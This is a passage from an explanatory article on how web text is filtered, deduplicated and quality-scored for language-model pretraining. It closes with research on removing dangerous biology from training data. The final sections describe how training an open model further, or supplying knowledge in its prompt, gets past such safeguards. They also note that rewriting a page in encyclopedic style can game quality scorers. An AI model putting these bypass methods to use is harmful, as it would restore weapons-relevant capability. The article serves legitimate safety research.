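Li and colleagues dealt with the same problem by loosening the rules. Besides halving the minimum length, they raised the limit on symbols per word from 0.1 to 0.38 and lowered the required alphabetic share from 0.8 to 0.26. They dropped five rules, including those on bullets and ellipses, and let pages that their classifier labelled as mathematics, science or code skip this stage. In their checks on samples, 90% of the pages that the new rules removed were removed correctly. However, the looser rules also let more poor pages through to the next stage, which has to remove them using a learned quality score.

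### Removing copies

The simplest way to find repeated text is to run each document through a hash function, which turns text into a short code. Identical texts get identical codes, so software can keep one document per code. This step alone took Reflection from 245 billion pages to 97 billion. But changing a single comma produces a different code, so lightly edited copies remain.

To find those, most teams use MinHash. The method first breaks each document into overlapping runs of words or tokens. With runs of two words, "pack the bearings with fresh grease" and "pack the bearings with clean grease" each contain five pairs. They share three, out of seven different pairs overall, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. (This ratio is the Jaccard similarity.)

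Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take far too long, so MinHash replaces each document with a short signature. A hash function gives every word pair a number, and the software records only the lowest number in each document. It then repeats this with other hash functions. Here is an invented example with four:

| Word pair | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
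| pack the | both | 41 | 8 | 77 | 30 |
| the bearings | both | 12 | 63 | 25 | 59 |
| bearings with | both | 87 | 35 | 52 | 14 |
| with fresh | first | 30 | 91 | 19 | 66 |
| fresh grease | first | 66 | 47 | 80 | 22 |
| with clean | second | 55 | 20 | 94 | 9 |
| clean grease | second | 73 | 58 | 38 | 71 |

The signatures are (12, 8, 19, 14) and (12, 8, 25, 9), which match in two of four places. For each hash function, the lowest of the seven numbers is equally likely to belong to any of the seven pairs, and the signatures match only when it belongs to a shared pair. The chance of a match in each place is therefore 3/7, which is the similarity, and with more hash functions the share of matching places gets closer to 3/7.

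The last trick, locality-sensitive hashing, avoids comparing every signature with every other. It cuts signatures into bands and compares two documents only if they agree on at least one whole band. With b bands of r numbers each, documents of similarity s have this chance of becoming candidates:

> 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With 20 bands of five numbers, the chance is about 0.6% at a similarity of 0.2, 25% at 0.43 and 99.96% at 0.8. Changing one word on a 750-word page leaves the similarity above 0.99 if no word pair repeats, so the software would almost certainly find the copy.

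Teams handle matches differently. Reflection checks most candidates by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. It then keeps the copy that ranks higher on a list of preferred sources and on quality, whereas the Olmo team keeps the latest copy. Reflection accepts that it will wrongly remove some pages in return for speed. It uses similar word-run comparisons to remove pages that overlap with its tests, dropping any page that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in any test item.

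MinHash misses pages that share a template but differ in the details, such as salary calculators for every American state. Li and colleagues found groups of hundreds of thousands of such documents. To remove them, the team used a model that places texts with similar meanings close together, and gave each document points for every close neighbour. A neighbour with a similarity of at least 0.99 added 8 points, and a document was removed only if it scored more than 10, so one match was never enough. This reduced the false positive rate among the closest matches from 37.5% to 28%, which is still high. Near-copy removal had already cut the collection by about two thirds, and this step removed about a fifth of what was left.

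### Deduplication changes the weights

Deduplication changes q. If 500 local newspapers print the same agency report, training on the raw crawl draws that report 500 times as often as an article that appeared once. After deduplication, training draws the two equally often.

Suppose that in the earlier example of a disputed statement, with 90 pages for A and 10 for B, the A pages are all reprints of one article and the B pages are independent. Deduplication leaves one page for A and ten for B, so the best prediction for A falls from 0.90 to 0.09. If 90 people had each written their own page in favour of A, the prediction would stay at 0.90.

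There is a good case for deduplication, because ninety reprints are closer to one piece of evidence than to ninety, and repeated text encourages memorisation. But editors may reprint something because it is important or reliable, and deduplication discards that information. It also favours claims that people retell in their own words, so a rumour with a thousand different wordings keeps all its weight while thousands of exact copies of an official safety notice are reduced to one.

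Deduplication removes most repeated captures of an unchanged page, which also weakens an argument that Burns reports from search-marketing specialists. They reason that Common Crawl visits well-linked sites more often, so those sites appear in more archives and make up a larger share of the training data. A well-linked site can still gain because the crawler saves more of its different pages, but this is an inference, and nobody in Burns's account has measured the effect on a model.

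### How the mix of topics changes

Li and colleagues tracked 26 broad topics through each stage of CuraWeb. Their loosened rules barely changed the mix of topics: the shares of arts, shopping and online communities fell by 0.2% to 0.7%. A classifier for templated text removed mostly advertising, while the Gopher-style rules removed pages fairly evenly from all topics.

The learned filter that followed was more selective. It removed adult content, online communities, games and reference pages at well above the average rate, but removed hardly any pages about religion or clothing. It rejected pages mainly for broken form, such as garbled text and sentence fragments. This may count against discussion threads more than articles, regardless of the quality of the information in them.

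The team summarised the balance of topics as entropy, which is highest when all topics are equally common. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an equivalent number of equally common topics, which is easier to read:

| Stage or corpus | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of equal topics |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.442 | 21.7 |
| After the rules | 4.419 | 21.4 |
| After the learned filter | 4.428 | 21.5 |
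| After removing near-copies | 4.427 | 21.5 |
| After removing similar meanings | 4.417 | 21.4 |
| After a filter for content value | 4.330 | 20.1 |
| After final sampling | 4.295 | 19.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu, for comparison | 3.733 | 13.3 |

CuraWeb's range of topics narrows almost entirely in the last two steps, which favour pages that score well for knowledge and usefulness. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus selected for educational value, is much narrower, with 48% of its documents in its three largest topics.

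These figures describe a pipeline designed to preserve variety, so they are weak evidence of what the conventional thresholds would do to the same pages. Twenty-six topics are also a coarse measure. If manufacturers' pages replaced every amateur repair guide on the same subjects, the entropy would stay the same.

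## How is a page's quality scored, and does the score help?

Pages that pass the rules still range from encyclopedia articles to filler written to attract search traffic. Most teams sort them with a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page. The score can determine whether the cyclist's page stays in the corpus and, in a pipeline such as Olmo 3's, how often it appears in training.

### How a classifier learns what "good" means

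Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, built classifiers for French, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. For each language, they drew 100,000 positive examples, the text a classifier should learn to recognise as good, from sources such as exam questions, instructions with answers, chatbot conversations and Wikipedia. They used an equal number of random pages from the web corpus FineWeb2 as negative examples, assuming that most would be boilerplate, informal prose or noise. Nobody labelled those pages individually, so an excellent guide in the random sample would also count as a negative example.

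XLM-RoBERTa, an existing language model, then converted each document into 768 numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other. A small network learned to turn these numbers into a score, close to 1 for positive examples and close to 0 for negative ones. The team scored the whole corpus, kept roughly the top 10%, and tested this selection by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens.

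A score like this measures resemblance. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the ideal classifier gives a page of type x the score

> s(x) = h(x) / (h(x) + w(x))

Here h(x) is that type's share of the positive examples, and w(x) is its share of the random web pages. Suppose repair guides make up 0.1% of the positive examples and 0.4% of the random web pages (invented figures). The cyclist's page then scores 0.2, however good its instructions are. If the team adds repair manuals to the positive examples, so that this type's share of them rises to 1.6%, the same page scores 0.8.

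The choice of negative examples may also matter. Turki and colleagues trained a second round of classifiers on harder negatives, pages that the first classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles. They describe these pages as fluent text of little use, such as repetitive procedural content, but that description could easily fit a guide to regreasing a hub. With the harder negatives, the French model's average benchmark score rose from 40.9% to 41.7%. This gain could be chance, because the average also moved by 0.8 points when the team changed only the random sample behind the classifier.

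Choosing the cut-off is a separate decision from scoring the pages. When the team used a classifier trained on many languages and kept 15% of French pages instead of 10%, the average score rose from 40.6% to 42.1%. Arabic has less text to spare, and a model trained on the best 56% of Arabic pages averaged 37.6%, compared with 37.0% for one trained on ten copies of the best 10%.

### Reddit votes, Wikipedia citations and chatbot answers

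The best-known English corpora used very different positive examples. For WebText, the training set for GPT-2, OpenAI collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma (upvotes minus downvotes) and didn't use a classifier. For GPT-3, it used WebText as some of the positive examples for a classifier, so Reddit users' votes also affected which pages from the wider web entered the training set.

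| Corpus or model | What counted as good | How the developers used it |
|---|---|---|
| WebText, for GPT-2 (2019) | Pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma | Kept only these pages |
| GPT-3 (2020) | WebText, Wikipedia and books | Kept pages at random, with better odds for higher scores |
| LLaMA (2023) | Pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references | Dropped pages that the classifier didn't take for references |
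| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | Answers to instructions, mostly by GPT-4, and popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | Kept the top 10% of pages that had passed earlier filters |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Pages that Meta's Llama 3 70B rated as educational | Kept pages scoring at least 3 out of 5 |

GPT-3's filter had no fixed cut-off. OpenAI compared each page's score s with a random number, using a formula that works out to

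> chance of keeping the page = (2 − s)⁻⁹

A page that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, a page that scored 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and even a page that scored zero had about a 0.2% chance. So a few pages unlike the reference text got through.

FineWeb-Edu, from Hugging Face, replaced the reference collection with a written definition. Llama 3 rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5 by adding up points, including one for introducing ideas relevant to a school curriculum. Running such a large model over the whole web would have cost too much, so the team trained a much smaller one to copy its ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, note that the smaller model is built on a 110-million-parameter model that can read at most 512 tokens, or about half of the cyclist's page.

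### Scoring in 2026

Strict filters leave developers short of text. *Recycling the Web* (2025) observes that teams sometimes discard up to 99% of what they collect while worrying that human-written text will run out. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC*, an early response, contains 4.4 trillion tokens of original web text and 1.9 trillion of synthetic text. NVIDIA reports that it offers four times as much unique text as DCLM's corpus at similar quality. Training on only the best part of Nemotron-CC raises MMLU scores by more than five points over DCLM.

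Many developers now use scores to sort pages, so a low score makes a page rarer in training without removing it. For example, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project to build language models, divides text into five quality bands and 40 topics, then runs experiments to decide how often to draw from each of the 200 combinations. Held considers some low-quality documents useful because a model will have to process plenty of messy text once people use it.

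Developers are also starting to replace the single score with several labels. For the mid-training of *InfiX-V1* (2026), a trained scorer marks each document's subject, educational level and difficulty, so the team can assemble a new mixture without training another classifier. A second filter keeps documents that a reference model predicts better after further pretraining, but rejects those where the improvement is extreme. For *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian company Yandex looks for gaps in the facts its corpus covers and selects web pages to fill them. By that standard, the cyclist's page could be valuable because the corpus has few others about three-speed hubs.

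The most radical change is to have a language model do both text extraction and quality filtering. In Liang's *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a model follows a written specification of useful training data to either turn a page's raw code into clean training text or discard the page. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Liang tested the text on models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters. Their loss, measured in bits per byte of text, was up to 12.9% lower than with either older method.

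Since the full method is too slow for the whole web, three small models, run one after another, learned to imitate it. They agree with the large model on 94.6% of decisions to keep or drop a page. Training on their output still lowered the best loss by a further 5.3–9.1% for the two larger model sizes. Liang used them to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens. People can read and dispute a written specification, which is hard to do with a classifier's 100,000 positive examples.

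### What the score measures

In its account of building FineWeb, Hugging Face calls text "lower quality" if it lowers the model's performance. Xu and colleagues similarly define an example as high-quality if training on it improves the target objective from the model's current state. By that definition, a page can be high-quality early in training but not later, after the model has read many similar pages. A classifier that scores pages before training starts can't account for this change. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that familiar quality signals don't always match measured usefulness, and that researchers should trace which data helped a model and turn the findings into reusable criteria.

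Saada and colleagues (2025) found in *The Data-Quality Illusion* that filtering pages by classifier score can improve a language model's benchmark results without lowering its loss on the high-quality text used to train the classifier. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, this happens because the selected pages resemble only a filtered subset of that text.

The formula for s(x) shows how this can happen. Suppose biographies make up 30% of the reference text and 10% of the web, while physics explanations make up 1% of the reference text and 0.1% of the web (these figures are also invented). Biographies then score 0.75 and physics explanations score 0.91. A cut-off of 0.8 removes every biography, even though biographies are thirty times as common as physics explanations in the reference text. A model trained on the remaining pages is unlikely to predict the reference text better, but it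 may well do better on a physics test.

The benchmark gains also need careful interpretation, because Turki and colleagues included translated MMLU questions and regional exam questions from INCLUDE among their positive examples, then tested their models on versions of both. Filtering with the French classifier raised the French INCLUDE score from 38.7% to 41.5%, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, from 48.8% to 47.5%. The classifier seems to have favoured text that resembles exams, with some loss of other kinds of knowledge. A page that reprints test questions might score very highly. Common Crawl highlights work by Godey and colleagues (2026), on English and French data, as showing that neural quality filters amplify benchmark contamination, the presence of test material in training text.

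In the 2024 QuRating experiments, described by Xu and colleagues, selecting pages for their writing style gave the lowest perplexity (a measure of prediction error) but hardly improved results on other tasks compared with choosing pages at random.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how a document's style influences its quality score. They took 100,000 random documents from FineWeb and asked a large language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to rewrite each in the style of a Wikipedia article while preserving the information. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers from NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC project.

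| Classifier | Average rise in score | Average before rewriting | Average after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 0.43 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 0.41 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.49 |

The averages moved by less than half a point, enough to carry many documents over the cut-off of 3. According to the paper's abstract, FineWeb-Edu's classifier would reverse its decision on about 7% of documents, but the figure in the detailed results is 6%. The detailed figures for the other two classifiers are 5% for NemoCurator Nemotron and just over 7% for NemoCurator Mixtral. Since FineWeb-Edu keeps only around a tenth of its source text, a shift of 6% or 7% is large.

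Part of the increase may be deserved, because a rewriting model can remove clutter and make an explanation clearer, though it can also introduce mistakes. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz treat their percentages as approximate. Still, the cyclist could probably improve the page's chances by replacing "I always pack mine with marine grease" with an impersonal paragraph on hub maintenance, without knowing anything more about hubs. Someone who wants to spread propaganda could use the same method.

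Some of the problem comes from the large model whose ratings the classifier copies. Master's students rated 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, with three students rating each page. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. These were the pages whose scores had risen most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

### Whose writing scores badly

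A classifier that rewards resemblance to chosen texts will tend to favour people who write in a similar way. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues built a filter like GPT-3's and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas, were more likely to pass. The filter's scores also did not correspond to other measures of good writing, including literary acclaim and factual reliability.

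*AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) examined whose writing the filters remove, using pages where website owners describe themselves. It applied ten quality and language filters to descriptions from 10.3 million sites. Some of the quality classifiers behaved like topic filters, favouring certain subjects and so the people who write about them. The filters meant to select English also missed some English from particular parts of the world, so a page by a writer there can be excluded before its quality is scored.

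More recent measurements confirm the preference for certain topics. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to score 20,000 pages in each of 26 subject areas. Science scored among the highest, and at the usual cut-offs some subjects were clearly overrepresented. Rewriting the pages in Wikipedia style raised the average score in all 26 subjects. Both subject and style therefore affect a page's score, and a hobbyist writing informally about bicycles is at a disadvantage on both.

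Many other languages don't have enough good native text to train a classifier, so Turki and colleagues tested whether examples from different languages could be used instead. A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages in nearly the same order as one trained on French, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean the same order). The French model trained on the pages this classifier selected averaged 41.5%, against 40.9% with the French classifier, a difference smaller than the effect of changing the random sample.

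Such transfer is convenient for languages with few resources. But Turki and colleagues can't tell whether the classifier detects general quality or formatting habits that recur across languages, such as Wikipedia's layout and the templates of instruction datasets. If formatting explains the result, the classifier will give low scores to much of the online writing of communities that mostly use other formats. A classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and other Romance languages agreed less well with the French one, at 0.71, so borrowing examples from a related language isn't necessarily safer.

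These newer experiments measure topic, style and language, and don't identify the writers. It is therefore uncertain whether the gap between rich and poor schools persists in scorers like FineWeb-Edu's, though the preference for formal writing gives some reason to expect it.

### Filtering on a limited budget

Despite these faults, filtering clearly helps when a developer can afford to train on only part of the available text. FineWeb-Edu, according to Turki and colleagues, matched models trained on 350 billion tokens of unfiltered English with a tenth as many tokens. Their own experiments gave smaller but fairly consistent gains:

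| Language | Average score, no quality filter | With a classifier for that language | With a classifier for many languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 39.5% | 40.9% | 40.6% |
| Spanish | 36.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| Chinese | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han combined public training recipes and public corpora from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on each pairing. At a compute budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The newer corpora also had broader crawls and better text extraction, so filtering can account for only part of the twelvefold gain.

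None of this shows that filtered text would still produce better models if compute were unlimited. *Advancement or Acceleration?* distinguishes reaching a given level of performance with less data from raising the best level a model can reach. It proves that when the training and target objectives coincide, curation can only reduce the data needed. When they differ, curation may also raise the best level. The paper proposes checking for this in advance by comparing an uncurated model's loss on its training text with its loss on the target text.

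### When unfiltered text wins

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied data filtering when compute is not the constraint. They drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM-Pool, which contains 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text from before 2023. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on these pools, often for many epochs. They compared datasets by the lowest loss each could produce at any model size and training length, averaged over text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, which is synthetic.

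For the smallest pool they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. The last column applies each percentage to 670 million tokens:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words must appear at least twice | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Not too repetitive | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
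| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

The unfiltered pool gave the worst results when compute was low but the best when there was enough of it. Even after 100 billion tokens of training, the 15-million-parameter model looked as if it would never do better on the pool than on the four looser filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the pool than on any of the five filters, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss was 3.37, from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the pool. Results on three benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

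Part of the explanation is probably that filtering leaves too little text. A model that trains on 10 billion tokens sees the whole pool about 15 times but the RefinedWeb version about 115 times, and by then there's little left to learn from it. DCLM-Baseline's 14 million tokens therefore seemed too few for a fair comparison, so the researchers gave it 100 million. The whole pool and the more loosely filtered versions still did better.

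The result goes beyond what *Advancement or Acceleration?* would predict. Two of the three test collections are filtered web text and the third is synthetic, so the target differed from the raw crawl. A filter could therefore in principle have produced a better final model, but none of these five did.

Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of junk to the pool: random strings of 10,000 invented words, each three to eight letters long, and new web pages with their words shuffled. The shuffled pages made the smallest model worse, whatever the amount. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with them than without them, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the pool. Even then, its loss was still falling when training stopped.

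Shuffled pages can help because they still show which words occur together. A scrambled sentence about Paris being the capital of France keeps "Paris" near "France". The random strings contain no such information. Larger models mostly learned to ignore them, though some of the gap remained. The shuffled text did harm the prediction of a document's first token, because no earlier words indicate whether the document is shuffled.

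The researchers explain the role of model size with a simplified linear model that has room for a limited number of patterns. If the data contain more separate tasks than that, some must be left out, and any junk the model learns leaves less room for useful text. If the model has room for all the tasks, the junk does no harm.

### From 10 billion tokens to the whole crawl

Real corpora are thousands of times larger than these pools, so the team measured how the crossing point changes with pool size. For the 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch on a pool of 670 million tokens, three on 2 billion and ten on 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, it overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but never on the largest. Unfiltered text therefore needs a bigger model and disproportionately more training to overtake RefinedWeb on a bigger pool.

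To extrapolate to all 240 trillion tokens, they used the standard estimate

> compute in FLOPs = 6 × training tokens × parameters

One projection assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other assumed four epochs. In both projections, unfiltered text overtakes RefinedWeb near 10³⁰ FLOPs. Mohri and colleagues put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, about 2,000 times below that point, and cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

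The two projections agree but describe very different training runs, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOPs would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on about 10 quadrillion tokens, or roughly 42 passes over the pool. With the same compute, four passes would mean just under 1 quadrillion tokens and a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The projections also extend 24,000-fold beyond the largest pool tested and compare raw text only with RefinedWeb. A looser 2026 filter, such as Liang's, might stay ahead of raw text for longer.

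Other conditions also differ from commercial practice. The experiments used no sampling weights, planned order, synthetic text or post-training. They tested only "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Their small random pools contained fewer duplicates than the whole crawl, and their text, from before 2023, contained little AI-generated material. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to remain important while compute is scarce. For now, developers have good reason to keep scoring pages, though the results weaken the assumption that a low-scoring page would harm the model.

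### False text that looks good

A large model can easily tell shuffled words and random strings from ordinary prose. False claims in well-written articles are harder to distinguish, and the junk experiments didn't include any. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn the wrong capital.

They argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl, based on a small check. They searched for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and asked GPT-5 mini whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported it and 0.23 refuted it. In world religions, the figures were 5.89 and zero. Most of the pages did neither. The questions cover textbook material that few people have a motive to dispute, so the check is weak evidence about subjects such as vaccines or elections,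 where many people publish polished falsehoods.

The paper's appendix sets out when a filter would help. In a simplified model that predicts answers in proportion to how often similar training text gives them, let p be the share of relevant text with the correct answer, t the share of that text the filter keeps, and f the share of the incorrect text it keeps. After filtering, the probability of the correct answer is

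> p / (p + (1 − p) × f / t)

If p is 0.9, a filter that keeps 20% of the correct pages and 10% of the incorrect ones raises the probability to 0.95, while one that keeps 10% of the correct pages and 20% of the incorrect ones lowers it to 0.82. The outcome depends on f/t, and a scorer that rewards encyclopedic style could raise or lower this ratio, depending on whether accurate or false pages look more like Wikipedia. If most people who know how to regrease a hub write like the cyclist, and the bad advice comes from neatly edited content farms, the filter will make the model's answer worse.

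## What do content filters remove, and what does the model lose?

A content filter removes text because of what it is about. It may drop a carefully edited virology paper for explaining how a virus becomes more infectious, even if the paper has an excellent quality score, but it would keep a garbled shoe advertisement that fails a quality check. Unlike a quality filter's mistakes, a content filter's mistakes fall mostly on harmless pages close to its target, so they can greatly reduce the amount of training text on a whole subject.

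### What developers look for

Child sexual abuse material is illegal to possess in most countries, so developers must remove it whatever the effect on the model. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found such material in a dataset used to train image generators. Software can recognise known images by comparing their digital fingerprints with a database, but detecting new images and written descriptions requires a classifier. Private data, such as phone numbers and home addresses, often appears on otherwise useful pages, so developers can blank out the details and keep the rest. Other filters screen for toxic language, such as insults, threats and hate speech, or for dangerous technical knowledge, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

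Developers publish little about their content filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) observed that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful text from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Reflection's November 2026 account of Beam is hardly more specific. The company removed "not safe for work" content and scrubbed sensitive personal data from all its pretraining text, and it plans to add detection for individual harms.

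### Word lists, classifiers and rare targets

A word list is the filter that needs the least computation. Software can search billions of pages for listed terms with very little computing power, but it can't tell a recipe for a pathogen from a hospital leaflet that names the same one. A classifier takes context into account but needs far more computation. Many pages don't need that check, so it makes sense to screen every page with the word list and send only the flagged ones to the classifier.

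O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, built a filter of this kind for text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A large language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on risky topics. The team compared these papers with general biology papers and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the risky set. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "viral assembly" but also "coronaviruses", "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". Any page with two or more of these terms went to the classifier. The whole procedure used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

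On a test collection, the word list flagged 98% of the risky documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were risky. That sounds tolerable, but over a third of the test collection was risky, and on the web such pages are far rarer. The general relation is

> share of flagged pages that are risky = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of all pages that are risky, r is the share of risky pages that the filter flags, and f is the share of harmless pages that it flags.

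Suppose that one web page in 1,000 is risky (an invented rate). A million pages then include 1,000 risky ones, and the list flags 980 of them if it works as well as it did in the test. In the team's pretraining corpus it flagged 8.42% of documents, which is 84,200 per million. So 83,220 of the flagged pages would be harmless, and only 1.2% would be risky. Now add a classifier that removes 95% of the risky pages it receives and 5% of the harmless ones (also invented):

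| Filter | Risky pages removed | Risky pages missed | Harmless pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 980 | 20 | 83,220 |
| Word list, then classifier | 931 | 69 | 4,161 |

The classifier saves about 79,000 harmless pages and lets another 49 risky ones through. The filter still removes more than four harmless pages for each risky one.

The cut-off matters just as much. When O'Brien and colleagues removed only pages that the classifier rated at least 50% likely to be risky, they removed 0.94% of pretraining documents (about 3.9 million) instead of 8.42% (about 34.5 million). For their main experiments, they preferred to remove too much rather than too little, using either the word list alone or a classifier cut-off of about 1%.

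### Removing dangerous biology

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. To train every model on the same 550 billion tokens, the team repeated some of the text that remained after filtering.

The team measured what the models had failed to learn with WMDP-Bio, the standard test. Each question has four options, and always choosing the longest one gives a score of 46%, so a model can beat random guessing without knowing the subject. To reduce this problem, the team removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate version of the test, the team gave the model each option separately and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

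| Filter in main pretraining | Filter in final phase | Risky biology, options shown | Risky biology, options hidden | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

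Filtering brought the models down to about chance when the options were hidden. When the options were shown, the models still did noticeably better than chance, perhaps because some clues remained in the wording. General ability hardly changed. The apparent improvement in two rows comes largely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, so it is weak evidence that filtering helps. The general tests can't rule out losses in narrow, harmless specialities close to the filtered topic, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing this much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

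Filtering had a clearer advantage when someone tried to teach the model the missing knowledge. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. Earlier safeguards were added after pretraining and usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of risky biology. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much training in absolute terms. They think attackers would struggle most to find good text, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

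Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with and without text that a classifier had marked as harmful. They kept the number of training examples equal by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool. Filtering lowered accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, it removed a third of the measurable knowledge. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the test had little room to show a large effect. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant drop, though the maths results were noisy.

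Chen and colleagues tried a two-stage filter, but it did not work. In tests on documents written by a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate at identifying harmful text, slightly ahead of a small classifier trained for the job. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team had it recheck what the small classifier flagged. A model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained without filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. A stronger second stage therefore doesn't guarantee a better filter, and a developer has to train a model to find out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the need for such experiments among the main obstacles, describing them as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

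### Removing words and keeping the page

Much of the harmless text in the base-rate example is lost because the filter discards whole pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the unwanted tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while preserving knowledge of biology.

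The researchers labelled medical tokens in a sample of documents using features inside an existing language model, then trained a small classifier to imitate the labels. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. They then tested loss masking, which gives medical tokens zero weight in the loss but leaves them visible to the model, and removal, which also replaces each of those tokens with a placeholder.

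For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did. The gap between the two methods widened with model size. An unfiltered model could match the medical ability of the largest token-filtered models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document-filtered models of that size. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one filtered model, when asked about dry lips, suggested cancer and heart disease. The token-filtered models also did slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, but showed no visible loss in other subjects.

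Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. After the same refusal training, models trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests any more often. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They favour the explanation that a token-filtered model learns to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. The token-filtered model was worse at separating neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily make it answer questions about one and refuse the other.

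The 7,000-fold figure may not carry over from medicine, a broad subject with its own vocabulary, to knowledge of a particular weapon, which is much narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking, a different safeguard that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, prevented the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences held up when a model was both trained further and given the abstract.

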